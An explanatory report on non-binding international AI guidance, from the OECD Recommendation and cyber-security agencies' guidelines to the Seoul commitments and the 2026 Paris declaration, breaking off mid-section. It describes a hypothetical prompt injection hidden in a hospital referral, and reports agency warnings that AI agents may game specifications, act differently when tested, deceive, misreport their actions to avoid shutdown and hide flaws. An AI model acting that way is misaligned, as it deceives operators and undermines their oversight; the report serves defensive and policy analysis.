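# Non-binding international AI guidance: what it covers, what it leaves out, and whether it changes what developers do

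## What non-binding AI guidance is and who issues it

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace in Paris where heads of government and the chiefs of several AI companies signed a declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI models. About fifty people took part, in person or by video link, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies promised, among other things, to keep a working way to shut down their models. The declaration has no deadline or penalty clause, though a company that signed it and changed nothing might face criticism.

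Lawyers call non-binding guidance soft law. It sets out what actors should do but creates no obligation that a court can enforce. Binding law means a statute, regulation or treaty whose breach can lead to a legal penalty or remedy. Since 2019, governments have agreed on about a dozen international soft-law texts on AI. Outside the European Union, which has a binding AI Act, these texts are nearly all the international rules written for AI developers, the organisations that train AI models or build systems on them.

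The Paris declaration is informal enough that its list of signatories differs between published copies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian one. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

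### Why governments choose soft law

The most obvious reason to issue non-binding guidance is speed. In May 2018 a committee of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, decided to gather experts to work on principles for AI. The experts met four times, and ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, a year after the committee's decision, which is quick for a text that so many governments had to accept. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, instead wrote a treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI instruments, but the treaty still awaited ratification and was not yet binding.

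Treaties tend to be delayed at ratification. A head of government can sign a declaration in an afternoon, but a treaty usually goes to a parliament, which may take years to approve it or may reject it.

Soft law is also easier to revise, which gives a government good reason to prefer it when it does not know which AI rules it will want in three years. By 2023 the OECD needed to clarify that its definition of an AI system covered the new systems that generate text and images. Its committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. Ministers revised the Recommendation again in May 2024, adding passages on misinformation, misuse, and the ability to override or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

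Soft law also attracts signatories that a treaty probably would not. In *The Concept of Legalization*, an article by political scientists and lawyers on how far international agreements resemble law, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) observe that states often settle for weaker legal forms where they disagree about norms and guard their autonomy. Both conditions apply to AI. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, India and France, signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). That statement is separate from the declaration of November 2026. The same 58 countries seem unlikely to accept a common court for AI disputes.

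Even so, some governments refused to sign, most prominently those of the UK and the US, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. The British government disagreed with parts of the statement, and BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* reports that a spokesperson said it would join only initiatives that served the national interest. The refusals suggest that governments attach some weight to these texts, though that weight may be purely diplomatic and have little effect on what AI companies do.

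### Three families of text

The texts fall into three families according to who writes them and whom they address.

Statements of principle come from intergovernmental organisations and are mainly for governments. The OECD Recommendation's five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, the robustness and safety of AI systems, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on national policy, from investing in research to preparing for changes in the labour market. The OECD calls on "all AI actors", including companies, to apply the principles, but AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes the Recommendation as applying primarily to government. The OECD chose a non-binding form deliberately. Its Council can also issue Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. The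 OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment, with the expectation that governments "will do their best to implement" it.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2022) covers eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, health and the economy. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws where needed. The document also offers companies what it calls ethical guidance, but states are responsible for acting on the text.

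Cyber-security agencies issue technical guidance for the people who build and run AI systems. The main example is a 20-page document on secure AI development, published in November 2023 by agencies led by those of the UK and the United States. TechYes' *International agreement on AI safety gains signatures from 18 countries* (2023) describes its contents as general recommendations for companies, such as vetting software suppliers and protecting data from tampering. Penalties are less necessary for this kind of guidance than for most, because a company that follows it protects its own property.

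Finally, codes and commitments are texts that governments address to AI companies or that the companies sign themselves. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code of conduct for developers in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the companies signed a set of safety commitments. The Paris declaration also belongs in this category, but governments signed it alongside the companies and made promises of their own, such as offering whistleblowers a confidential channel.

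### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

- 22 May 2019: the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI. The G20 countries welcomed principles drawn from it the next month.
- 23 November 2021: UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the ethics of AI. The National's *UAE one of 193 countries to adopt global agreement on ethics* (2021) gives the number of states.
- 30 October 2023: the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.
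- 1 November 2023: governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in the UK, issued the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- 26 November 2023: cyber-security agencies from 18 countries released their guidelines for secure AI development.
- 3 May 2024: ministers revised the OECD Recommendation, mainly to keep up with generative AI.
- 21 May 2024: AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
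- 11 February 2025: 58 countries signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, without the United States or the UK.
- Late September 2026: technology executives signed an accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House. This is a national pledge.
- 9 November 2026: governments and AI companies signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also lists a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, a strategy from the African Union, the UN's Global Digital Compact and a UN resolution of August 2025. The texts build on one another. The Paris signatories credited both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for their own text.

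### Degrees of "non-binding"

The term "non-binding" describes only one feature of an international agreement. Abbott and colleagues rate agreements on obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the wording defines the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority outsiders have to apply the rules, interpret them and settle disputes). Each can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rates high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on security and co-operation in Europe, was explicitly not legally binding and delegated little authority, but it was moderately precise.

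The AI texts all rank low on obligation, however solemn their language. The headline of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called the September accord "morally binding". Abbott and colleagues define legal duties as different in kind from purely moral ones, so by their definition a morally binding accord imposes no legal obligation. The repeated use of "commit" in the Paris declaration does not create one either.

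So the important differences among the AI texts are in precision and delegation. Delegation can be split into whether anyone checks what the signatories do and whether a third party can rule on what the words mean.

Non-binding guidance varies in precision. The OECD's principle on safety says AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but no outsider can show that a company has fallen short until someone decides what is reasonable. The Paris declaration's promise of a means to shut down models is easier to test, because an inspector could ask to see it work. Vague wording matters more in international texts than in domestic law because there is seldom a court to interpret it, so the actors a rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A precise rule is not necessarily stricter than a vague one, though. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel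 at 50 miles per hour, who may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Checks on whether this guidance is followed are uneven. The OECD's digital policy committee must report to the Council on how the Recommendation is being carried out within five years of its revision, and at least every ten years after that. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that governments were implementing the text and that it remained "fully relevant". This review is a real check, but it is slow, it covered what governments did, and the committee was reviewing a Recommendation it had itself proposed. UNESCO asks its member states for regular progress reports. The Paris declaration assigns nobody to record whether signatories keep their commitments, although developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models where they consider it appropriate.

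No court or arbitrator interprets any of the texts on the list, since states almost never give an outside body judicial powers over promises they have declined to make legally binding. At national level, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys 101 legal and policy instruments. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding AI instrument of their own, and several of these, including Japan and Switzerland, have nothing stronger for general-purpose AI than guidance, a code of practice or an unenacted bill. Some national guidance nevertheless falls between binding law and unenforceable advice. The survey counts the word "should" as enforceable only where the body that issued it has enforcement powers. For example, a bank that reads in its regulator's guidance that it "should" test its AI models knows that the same regulator may inspect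 it next year.

### Compliance and effect

All of this describes the form of a text. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left results out of their definition, because if law is defined as something people obey, we can no longer ask whether it produces obedience. The same care is needed with AI guidance, because compliance and effect are easy to confuse. A company complies when its conduct matches the text, whatever the cause. The text's effect is the part of the company's conduct that would have been different without it.

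A developer can comply with guidance that has had no effect on it. Suppose a ten-person company in Oslo sells software that reads X-rays, and its largest customer, a hospital, requires it to vet its software suppliers and guard its training data against tampering. By doing both, the company complies with two recommendations in the agencies' 2023 guidelines. Nobody at the company has read the guidelines, and if nobody at the hospital has either, they may well have had no effect on the company. Guidance can also change what a developer does without bringing it into compliance. For example, a developer that had planned no outside testing might read a code that calls for it before every release, and then test every second release.

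It is easier to tell whether a company followed guidance than whether the guidance changed what it did, since checking compliance only requires comparing the text with a record of the company's actions. Establishing an effect requires judging what the company would have done without the guidance, when customers, competitors, insurers and binding laws were all influencing it too.

A common complaint about these texts is that they attend to the security of AI systems and neglect both economic disruption, such as large job losses, and catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths. Reading the texts is largely enough to check this complaint, but finding out whether they change how AI developers behave also requires evidence from outside them.

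## What the cyber-security agencies' guidance asks

The 18-country guidelines of November 2023 are the best evidence for the complaint that international guidance attends mainly to security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work, and AI companies contributed to the drafting. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is written for "providers", meaning any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A company can therefore be a provider without having trained a model, and the agencies name companies that build on other people's models as their main readers. The advice covers every kind of machine learning, and CISA (2023) noted in its announcement that this means "not just frontier models", the most capable models of the day.

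The agencies wrote the recommendations in the present tense, as if describing a company that already follows them ("You know where your assets reside"). In its launch notice, the NCSC called the document a "historic agreement" and its contents "suggested behaviours", and the second phrase is more accurate. The NCSC and CISA promised to review the text regularly and invited feedback on how companies had implemented it, but companies don't have to report anything.

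An example makes the advice easier to judge. Suppose a firm of fifteen people sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a hospital stay. A hospital doctor opens the patient's record and presses a button. The tool sends the notes over the internet to a large language model hosted by another company and returns a draft for the doctor to correct and sign. The firm wrote the software around the model but did not train it and cannot look inside it.

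### Secure design

The agencies first want the provider to be confident that AI is the right way to do the job. The letter firm doesn't need AI for all of it. Ordinary software can copy the patient's name, the dates and the list of medicines from the record without adding a drug that isn't there. The firm then needs the model only for the paragraphs about what happened.

The next step is a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how, and with what consequences. Prompt injection is probably the most important threat to this tool. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so anyone who can add text to the material can slip in an instruction. In the hospital's case, a scanned referral might contain a line in white type on a white background telling the model to record that the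 patient needs a strong opioid. The doctor would not see the line, but the model would read it and might follow it.

No known filter stops every such attack, so much of the agencies' advice is about limiting the damage. They recommend checking and cleaning inputs, putting guardrails around outputs, restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger, and giving each part of the system only the access it needs. Without this advice, a small firm might well connect its tool to the hospital's whole records system, because that is quick to set up and leaves room for new features. A firm that follows the advice gives the tool one patient's notes at a time and does not let it change the record or send letters. An injected instruction can then still spoil one draft, and a busy doctor may miss the error, but it cannot fetch another patient's file.

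The firm would also check the model host's security before signing a contract, and it would control what data leaves the hospital. The model can write a paragraph about a hip operation without the patient's name or address, so the tool can remove both and put them back afterwards.

### Secure development

AI products use components made by other people, such as software libraries, datasets and ready-made models. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these components to reach everyone who installs it. Models carry a particular risk because loading a model file can run code hidden in it. The agencies want providers to treat outside models as untrusted code, scan them and open them only in an isolated environment. Agencies from five of the countries, led by the US National Security Agency, repeated the point in a follow-up, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). It advises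 against running an imported model straight away on a company's main network.

The letter firm doesn't import a model, but it passes every patient's notes through a free library that turns scanned pages into text. Under the guidelines, it would get the library from a verified source, keep a list of all its components and their versions, and hold its suppliers to the standards it sets for itself. It would also have a fallback in case a supplier failed those standards, which for a hospital could mean going back to dictation.

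Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data or user feedback that a model learns from. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024), the agency that houses Australia's cyber-security centre, illustrates it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft tested on Twitter in 2016. Tay was trained on its conversations, and when users tweeted abuse at it, it began to abuse other users.

The firm could suffer something similar even though it doesn't train any models. Suppose it saves doctors' corrections and shows the best of them to the model as examples of good letters. Somebody with a stolen hospital login could then submit a few dozen "corrections" that each delete the warning about blood thinners. The agencies' guidance is to record where each example came from, keep old versions and be able to restore the last set known to be good.

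The firm has no such control over the data used to train the hosted model. The agencies acknowledge that companies further down the supply chain usually can't see enough to assess these risks. They conclude that the provider of a component should take responsibility for its security and tell customers about any risks it cannot remove. That division of work is sensible, but a fifteen-person firm can do little to make a large model host answer its questions.

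### Secure deployment

The third stage covers theft of the model, among other things. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. An attacker can try to steal the weights file directly, or send the model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct how it works or even some of its training data.

The 2023 text recommends guarding against both routes with standard security practice, controls on the query interface and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The NSA and its partners gave more detailed advice five months later. They advise operators to require two people for access to the weights, to store the weights in a separate and highly restricted part of the network, and to switch off any hardware connections that the storage doesn't need.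 They advise this because the weights embody large amounts of computing power, data that may be sensitive, and improvements in method.

All of that is work for the model's host. An attacker could steal other things from the letter firm: its access key for the model, the prompts it has written, and above all its logs, which contain patients' notes. The agencies ask providers to treat logs as sensitive data.

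The firm would also release the tool only after testing its security, including by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A tester might plant hidden instructions in fifty invented patient records and see how many reach the finished letter. The firm would then tell hospitals about the failures it could not fix, ship the tool with its safest settings switched on, and write a plan for when something goes wrong. It would also give hospitals the audit logs they need for their own investigations at no extra charge, so a company that normally sells such logs as a premium feature would lose revenue.

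### Secure operation and maintenance

The agencies want the provider to monitor a running system's inputs and outputs. A sudden change may indicate an intrusion, and a gradual one may mean that the data have drifted from the training data. The NSA guidance adds that frequent or repetitive queries can signal an automated attack. Privacy law limits how much of the input and output a hospital supplier can log.

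The recommendation on updates is the one most likely to change the letter firm's habits. If the host replaces its model, the new one might write shorter letters that sometimes leave out the date of the follow-up appointment. A firm with no routine for checking updates would find out only when a doctor complained. The agencies advise treating a major change of model as a new version of the product and testing it again. So the firm keeps two hundred invented cases with letters that doctors have approved, and runs them all through the new model before it switches. It can do this only if the host offers advance access to new models and keeps the old ones available for a time, which the agencies also ask hosts to do.

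Finally, providers should let outside researchers look for flaws and report them, and should publish what they learn when a problem could affect others. The agencies admit that building security in from the start takes "significant resources". The letter firm might need one of its fifteen employees to work on it full-time.

### What the firm never has to answer

The firm could do everything described so far without considering any of these questions:

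- Should the host have trained this model at all?
- Is there anything a model might be able to do that should lead its developer to stop, or to keep it from the public?
- Did the people whose writing trained the model agree to that?
- Are the letters worse for some patients than for others?
- What happens to the medical secretaries who used to type the letters?
- What happens to prices, and to hospitals, if nearly every such tool comes to depend on the same two or three model hosts?

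The agencies touch on several wider questions, but treat them as security matters. They ask whether a provider should train a new model, adapt an existing one or rent access, but judge the choice by the provider's own requirements. They ask for a record of where training data came from, which helps to trace tampering, but they do not address consent. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that the framework did not address how data is gathered or which uses of AI are appropriate. The agencies say providers should also test for safety and fairness before release, but declare those tests out of scope. To deal with misuse by customers, they ask providers to state which uses are prohibited, keep logs for investigating misuse, and apply controls, but they do not describe those controls.

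The agencies list information about "potentially unsafe capabilities" among the assets a company should guard, since a thief could use it. They also advise providers to explain riskier capabilities to users and to make users opt in before using them, but they don't name any capability that should stop a release. Their further reading includes a paper on catastrophic AI risks.

The gap is narrower than the list suggests in one respect, because the threat model should cover harm to "wider society" if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". A conscientious developer could interpret "behaves unexpectedly" broadly, though nothing in the text would push a less conscientious one to do so.

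### From builders to adopters

Agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have since written guidance for organisations that use AI. The NSA guidance of April 2024 was for organisations running systems that others had designed. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the five countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the alliance's first cyber-security guidance specifically on AI agents. An agent uses a language model to plan and take actions by itself, such as sending emails or approving payments, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text.

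The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs. | A purchasing agent can reach finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal. |
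| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely. | A customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker exploits the outdated permissions and moves on to billing and refunds. |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended, or somebody talks it into harm. | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both. |
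| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools. | Agents overload the system by handing tasks back and forth, then accept one another's invented outputs as true. |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an action. | Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and the scattered logs do not show which of them made the mistake. |

The agencies say organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Organisations that do use agents should extend their freedom in steps and keep them from writing to the logs that record what they do. They should also require a person's approval for actions that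 are costly or hard to reverse, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks is far stricter than anything in the 2023 guidelines. Suppose the letter firm releases a new version that reads the notes, writes the letter, sends it and books the follow-up appointment. Under that reading, the hospital should not buy it, however well the firm has built it, because patient records are among the most sensitive kinds of data.

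The agencies do not seem to expect everyone to follow literally the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they later explain how to arrange approvals for "high stakes actions", which an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would never need. An adopter can find support in the 30-page guidance either for refusing an agent or for deploying one with precautions.

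The guidance is still partly meant for developers. The agencies label the chapter on designing agents as most relevant to developers, and the chapters on deploying and operating them as most relevant to vendors and operators. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes the intended readers as organisations considering "developing or deploying" agents. But only the adopter can carry out the main recommendations, which concern access and choice of task. The hospital, whose only role under the 2023 guidelines was to receive the firm's advice, now has a long list of recommendations to carry out itself.

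### Harm without an attacker

Nearly every danger in the 2023 guidelines begins with someone who wants to do harm. In the 2026 guidance, some of the harm comes from the system itself. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the system meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. No attacker is involved, although one may benefit later.

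The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, warning that agents may behave differently when they detect a test and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception". An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a security flaw and conceal it. Their manual is for IT departments, but it includes the concerns of people who worry about loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

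The remedies are mostly security measures as well. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with what it does, checking its reports against independent logs, and testing whether it can get past its own safeguards. They also recommend that developers use training and testing methods that can expose specification gaming. This security approach is practical because limiting what an agent can access gives an organisation some protection whether the trouble comes from a hacker, a vague instruction or the model. But it also narrows the guidance to what a misbehaving agent could do to the organisation that runs it, and the agencies set no level of deception or capability at which a developer should withhold a model.

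### The statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the same Five Eyes agencies issued a statement predicting that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced that its Mythos models were better than any before them at finding flaws in software (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

The agencies addressed the statement to boards and executives in every industry. They ask leaders to expose fewer systems to the outside, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can access what, and rehearse for a breach. They concede that none of this advice is new. They also encourage defenders to use AI themselves.

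The 2023 guidance was about protecting AI systems, while this statement is mainly about attackers using them, and its advice is for the possible victims. It asks almost nothing of developers of frontier models. The closest it comes is a principle that software should be secure by design and a closing appeal to industry, "including vendors". The agencies assume that more capable models will arrive. But the NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* mentions that New Zealand's agency has access to frontier models and is working with their providers, so some of what the agencies ask of developers may never appear in published guidance.

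The advice suits the attacks that followed. In late November 2026 the NCSC described incidents in which AI agents had broken into organisations' systems, and its chief technology officer quoted the findings in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). The agents used common tools and exploited no new weaknesses, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. Faster updates and fewer exposed systems are reasonable defences against such attacks. However, the attackers ran their agents partly on "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download, and the June statement does not advise developers on whether to release such models.

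## What the codes and summit commitments ask

Since October 2023, governments have agreed four texts on the most capable AI models: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and the Paris declaration. A developer that follows them has to consider whether it should train a model at all. That question doesn't arise for a firm that rents a model to run the letter-drafting tool it sells to hospitals, and the texts don't cover that firm or nearly any other business that uses AI. They differ a good deal in how much they require of developers, but even the strictest, the Seoul commitments, lets each developer choose its own limits.

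### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States) and the EU negotiated the code in 2023, under Japan's presidency of the group. The G7 leaders welcomed it in a joint statement and promised to review it to keep it current with the technology (G7, 2023).

No company signed the code when it came out. The official text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt to many uses. Companies, universities, civil-society groups and public bodies may all endorse the code, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code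 of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The G7 gave no measure of "most advanced", such as the computing power used in training or a test score, so each developer has to judge whether the code applies to it.

CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, lists the code's eleven actions by topic. Spelled out a little, they are that a developer should:

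1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both its own tests and independent ones;
2. keep looking for weaknesses and patterns of misuse after release;
3. publish what each system can do, where it falls short, and which uses suit it;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
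6. protect model weights, data and servers, including from its own staff;
7. mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, where that is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
11. take care over the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

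The sixth action covers in one line much of what the cyber-security agencies take twenty pages to cover. The other ten go beyond security or have little to do with it. The last one touches on whether people have any say in the use of their writing to train a model, which the agencies did not address.

The first action lists dangers for developers to consider. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as bias and disinformation. The G7 did not set a threshold for any of them. The closest thing to a limit is a general statement that developers should not build or release systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code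 of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* summarises this as a prohibition, although the statement says only "should".

It is hard to say what would breach the code. A developer that never endorsed it has not promised to follow it. One that endorsed it and then released a major model without describing the model's limitations would plainly have failed the third action. But nobody can tell from the code whether a developer that spends two per cent of its research budget on safety is giving safety research priority, and the same problem arises wherever the G7 wrote "appropriate". The code has no penalty for falling short, though developers can now report to the OECD on how they apply it.

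### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The signatories included the United States and China, but no companies.

The declaration focuses on frontier models but also covers narrower systems that could cause similar harm. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were most concerned about cyber-security, biotechnology and disinformation, and acknowledged that developers might fail to keep a model in line with human intentions.

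The governments required almost nothing. They affirmed that developers of frontier models bear a special responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to test their models and be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop national policies that might well differ, and to meet again. A developer could not meaningfully breach this text, and a government could do so only by more or less ending its talks with the others.

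A few days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which made more specific requests of companies. It describes nine practices for a company's safety policy, and many leading developers had already committed to six of them in July 2023. The first of the nine, "responsible capability scaling", was newer. Before training more capable models, a company would decide which precautions each level of risk requires, and it would be ready to pause if those precautions were not in place. This was only a suggestion at Bletchley, but six months later it became the core of the Seoul commitments.

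### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

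*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a strict reading, few models qualify, and a company whose best model is six months behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to assess.

Each company committed to publishing a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the AI summit in France in February 2025. The framework has to describe a particular procedure. Suppose, for example, that the company whose model the letter firm rents is training a new model and worries about biological weapons.

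The company first sets a threshold, the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It might set the threshold at a model that can guide someone with a bachelor's degree in biology through making a known dangerous virus. It has to explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk.

The company must then test the model against the threshold before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. For example, it might recruit forty biology graduates for a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far they get. The company must also monitor how close a model is to the threshold, since coming close is a good reason to test the next version sooner.

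If the graduates with the model do far better, the company may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. The company then needs mitigations, and its framework should already describe how it will choose and apply them. It could train the model to refuse such questions, filter the model's answers, and secure the weights so that nobody can steal a copy and remove the refusals. It then estimates the remaining risk.

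If the remaining risk is below the threshold, the company may continue. If no mitigation can bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies do not promise to give up a product in any of the other three texts.

The company itself sets the threshold that its promise depends on. If it had set the threshold at a model that can design a new virus without human help, the same model with the same test results would fall well short. The company could then release it without any filter and still keep the Seoul commitments. The company also runs the tests, or chooses who does, and decides whether its mitigations are good enough.

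Real frameworks differ in this way, partly because the Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without naming any. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared several frameworks in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cyber-security and AI self-improvement, but leaves nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research. Google DeepMind treats all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one domain and also covers harmful manipulation.

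Companies also use different kinds of threshold. DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" describe what a model can do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), while Meta considers whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A model that offered no more help than tools already on the market might therefore reach one of DeepMind's thresholds but not Meta's. Even if two companies' models are both "below threshold", they may not be equally safe.

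The Seoul text puts some limits on the company's choice. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out the vaguest thresholds. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and their thresholds should align with international agreements that those governments have joined. The last condition could have mattered a great deal if governments had agreed on any thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that 27 countries promised at the end of the same summit to work on shared thresholds, including thresholds for AI help with making biological and chemical weapons. Two and a half years later, Stanciuc noted that the Paris declaration had no shared risk limits.

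The companies also affirmed a list of current good practices: red-teaming by insiders and outsiders, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated sound and images. Most of these resemble the Hiroshima actions. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the whole set, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and check that they follow their frameworks, so a company can comply by publishing a statement that no outsider is involved.

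Anyone could still see some breaches. A signatory with a frontier model might publish no framework by the deadline, publish one without thresholds, or leave out the explanation of how it chose them. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had not included this explanation. Whether the signatories have kept their commitments overall is a larger question, but there were at least frameworks to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers.

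The most serious breach would be a company releasing a model after its own tests had shown an intolerable risk. This would be much harder to see because the evidence would be inside the company. Moving the threshold is not necessarily a breach, because the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they say so publicly and give reasons. That is sensible in a field where the tests of 2024 are already out of date, but it also lets a company raise a limit shortly before its next model would have reached it.

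### The Paris declaration

The latest official list, which Government.nl published on 10 November 2026, has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The United States and China had both signed at Bletchley, and Google and Meta at Seoul, but none of the four signed in Paris. The Paris list includes only five of the sixteen original Seoul companies and no Chinese company. Some of those that did sign are not obvious makers of frontier models. Synthesia produces video avatars, for example, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have trained. The declaration contains promises by "developers of frontier models" but does not define a frontier model, so it is unclear how many of the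 nine companies on the list those promises apply to.

The signatories made three "strategic commitments" together.

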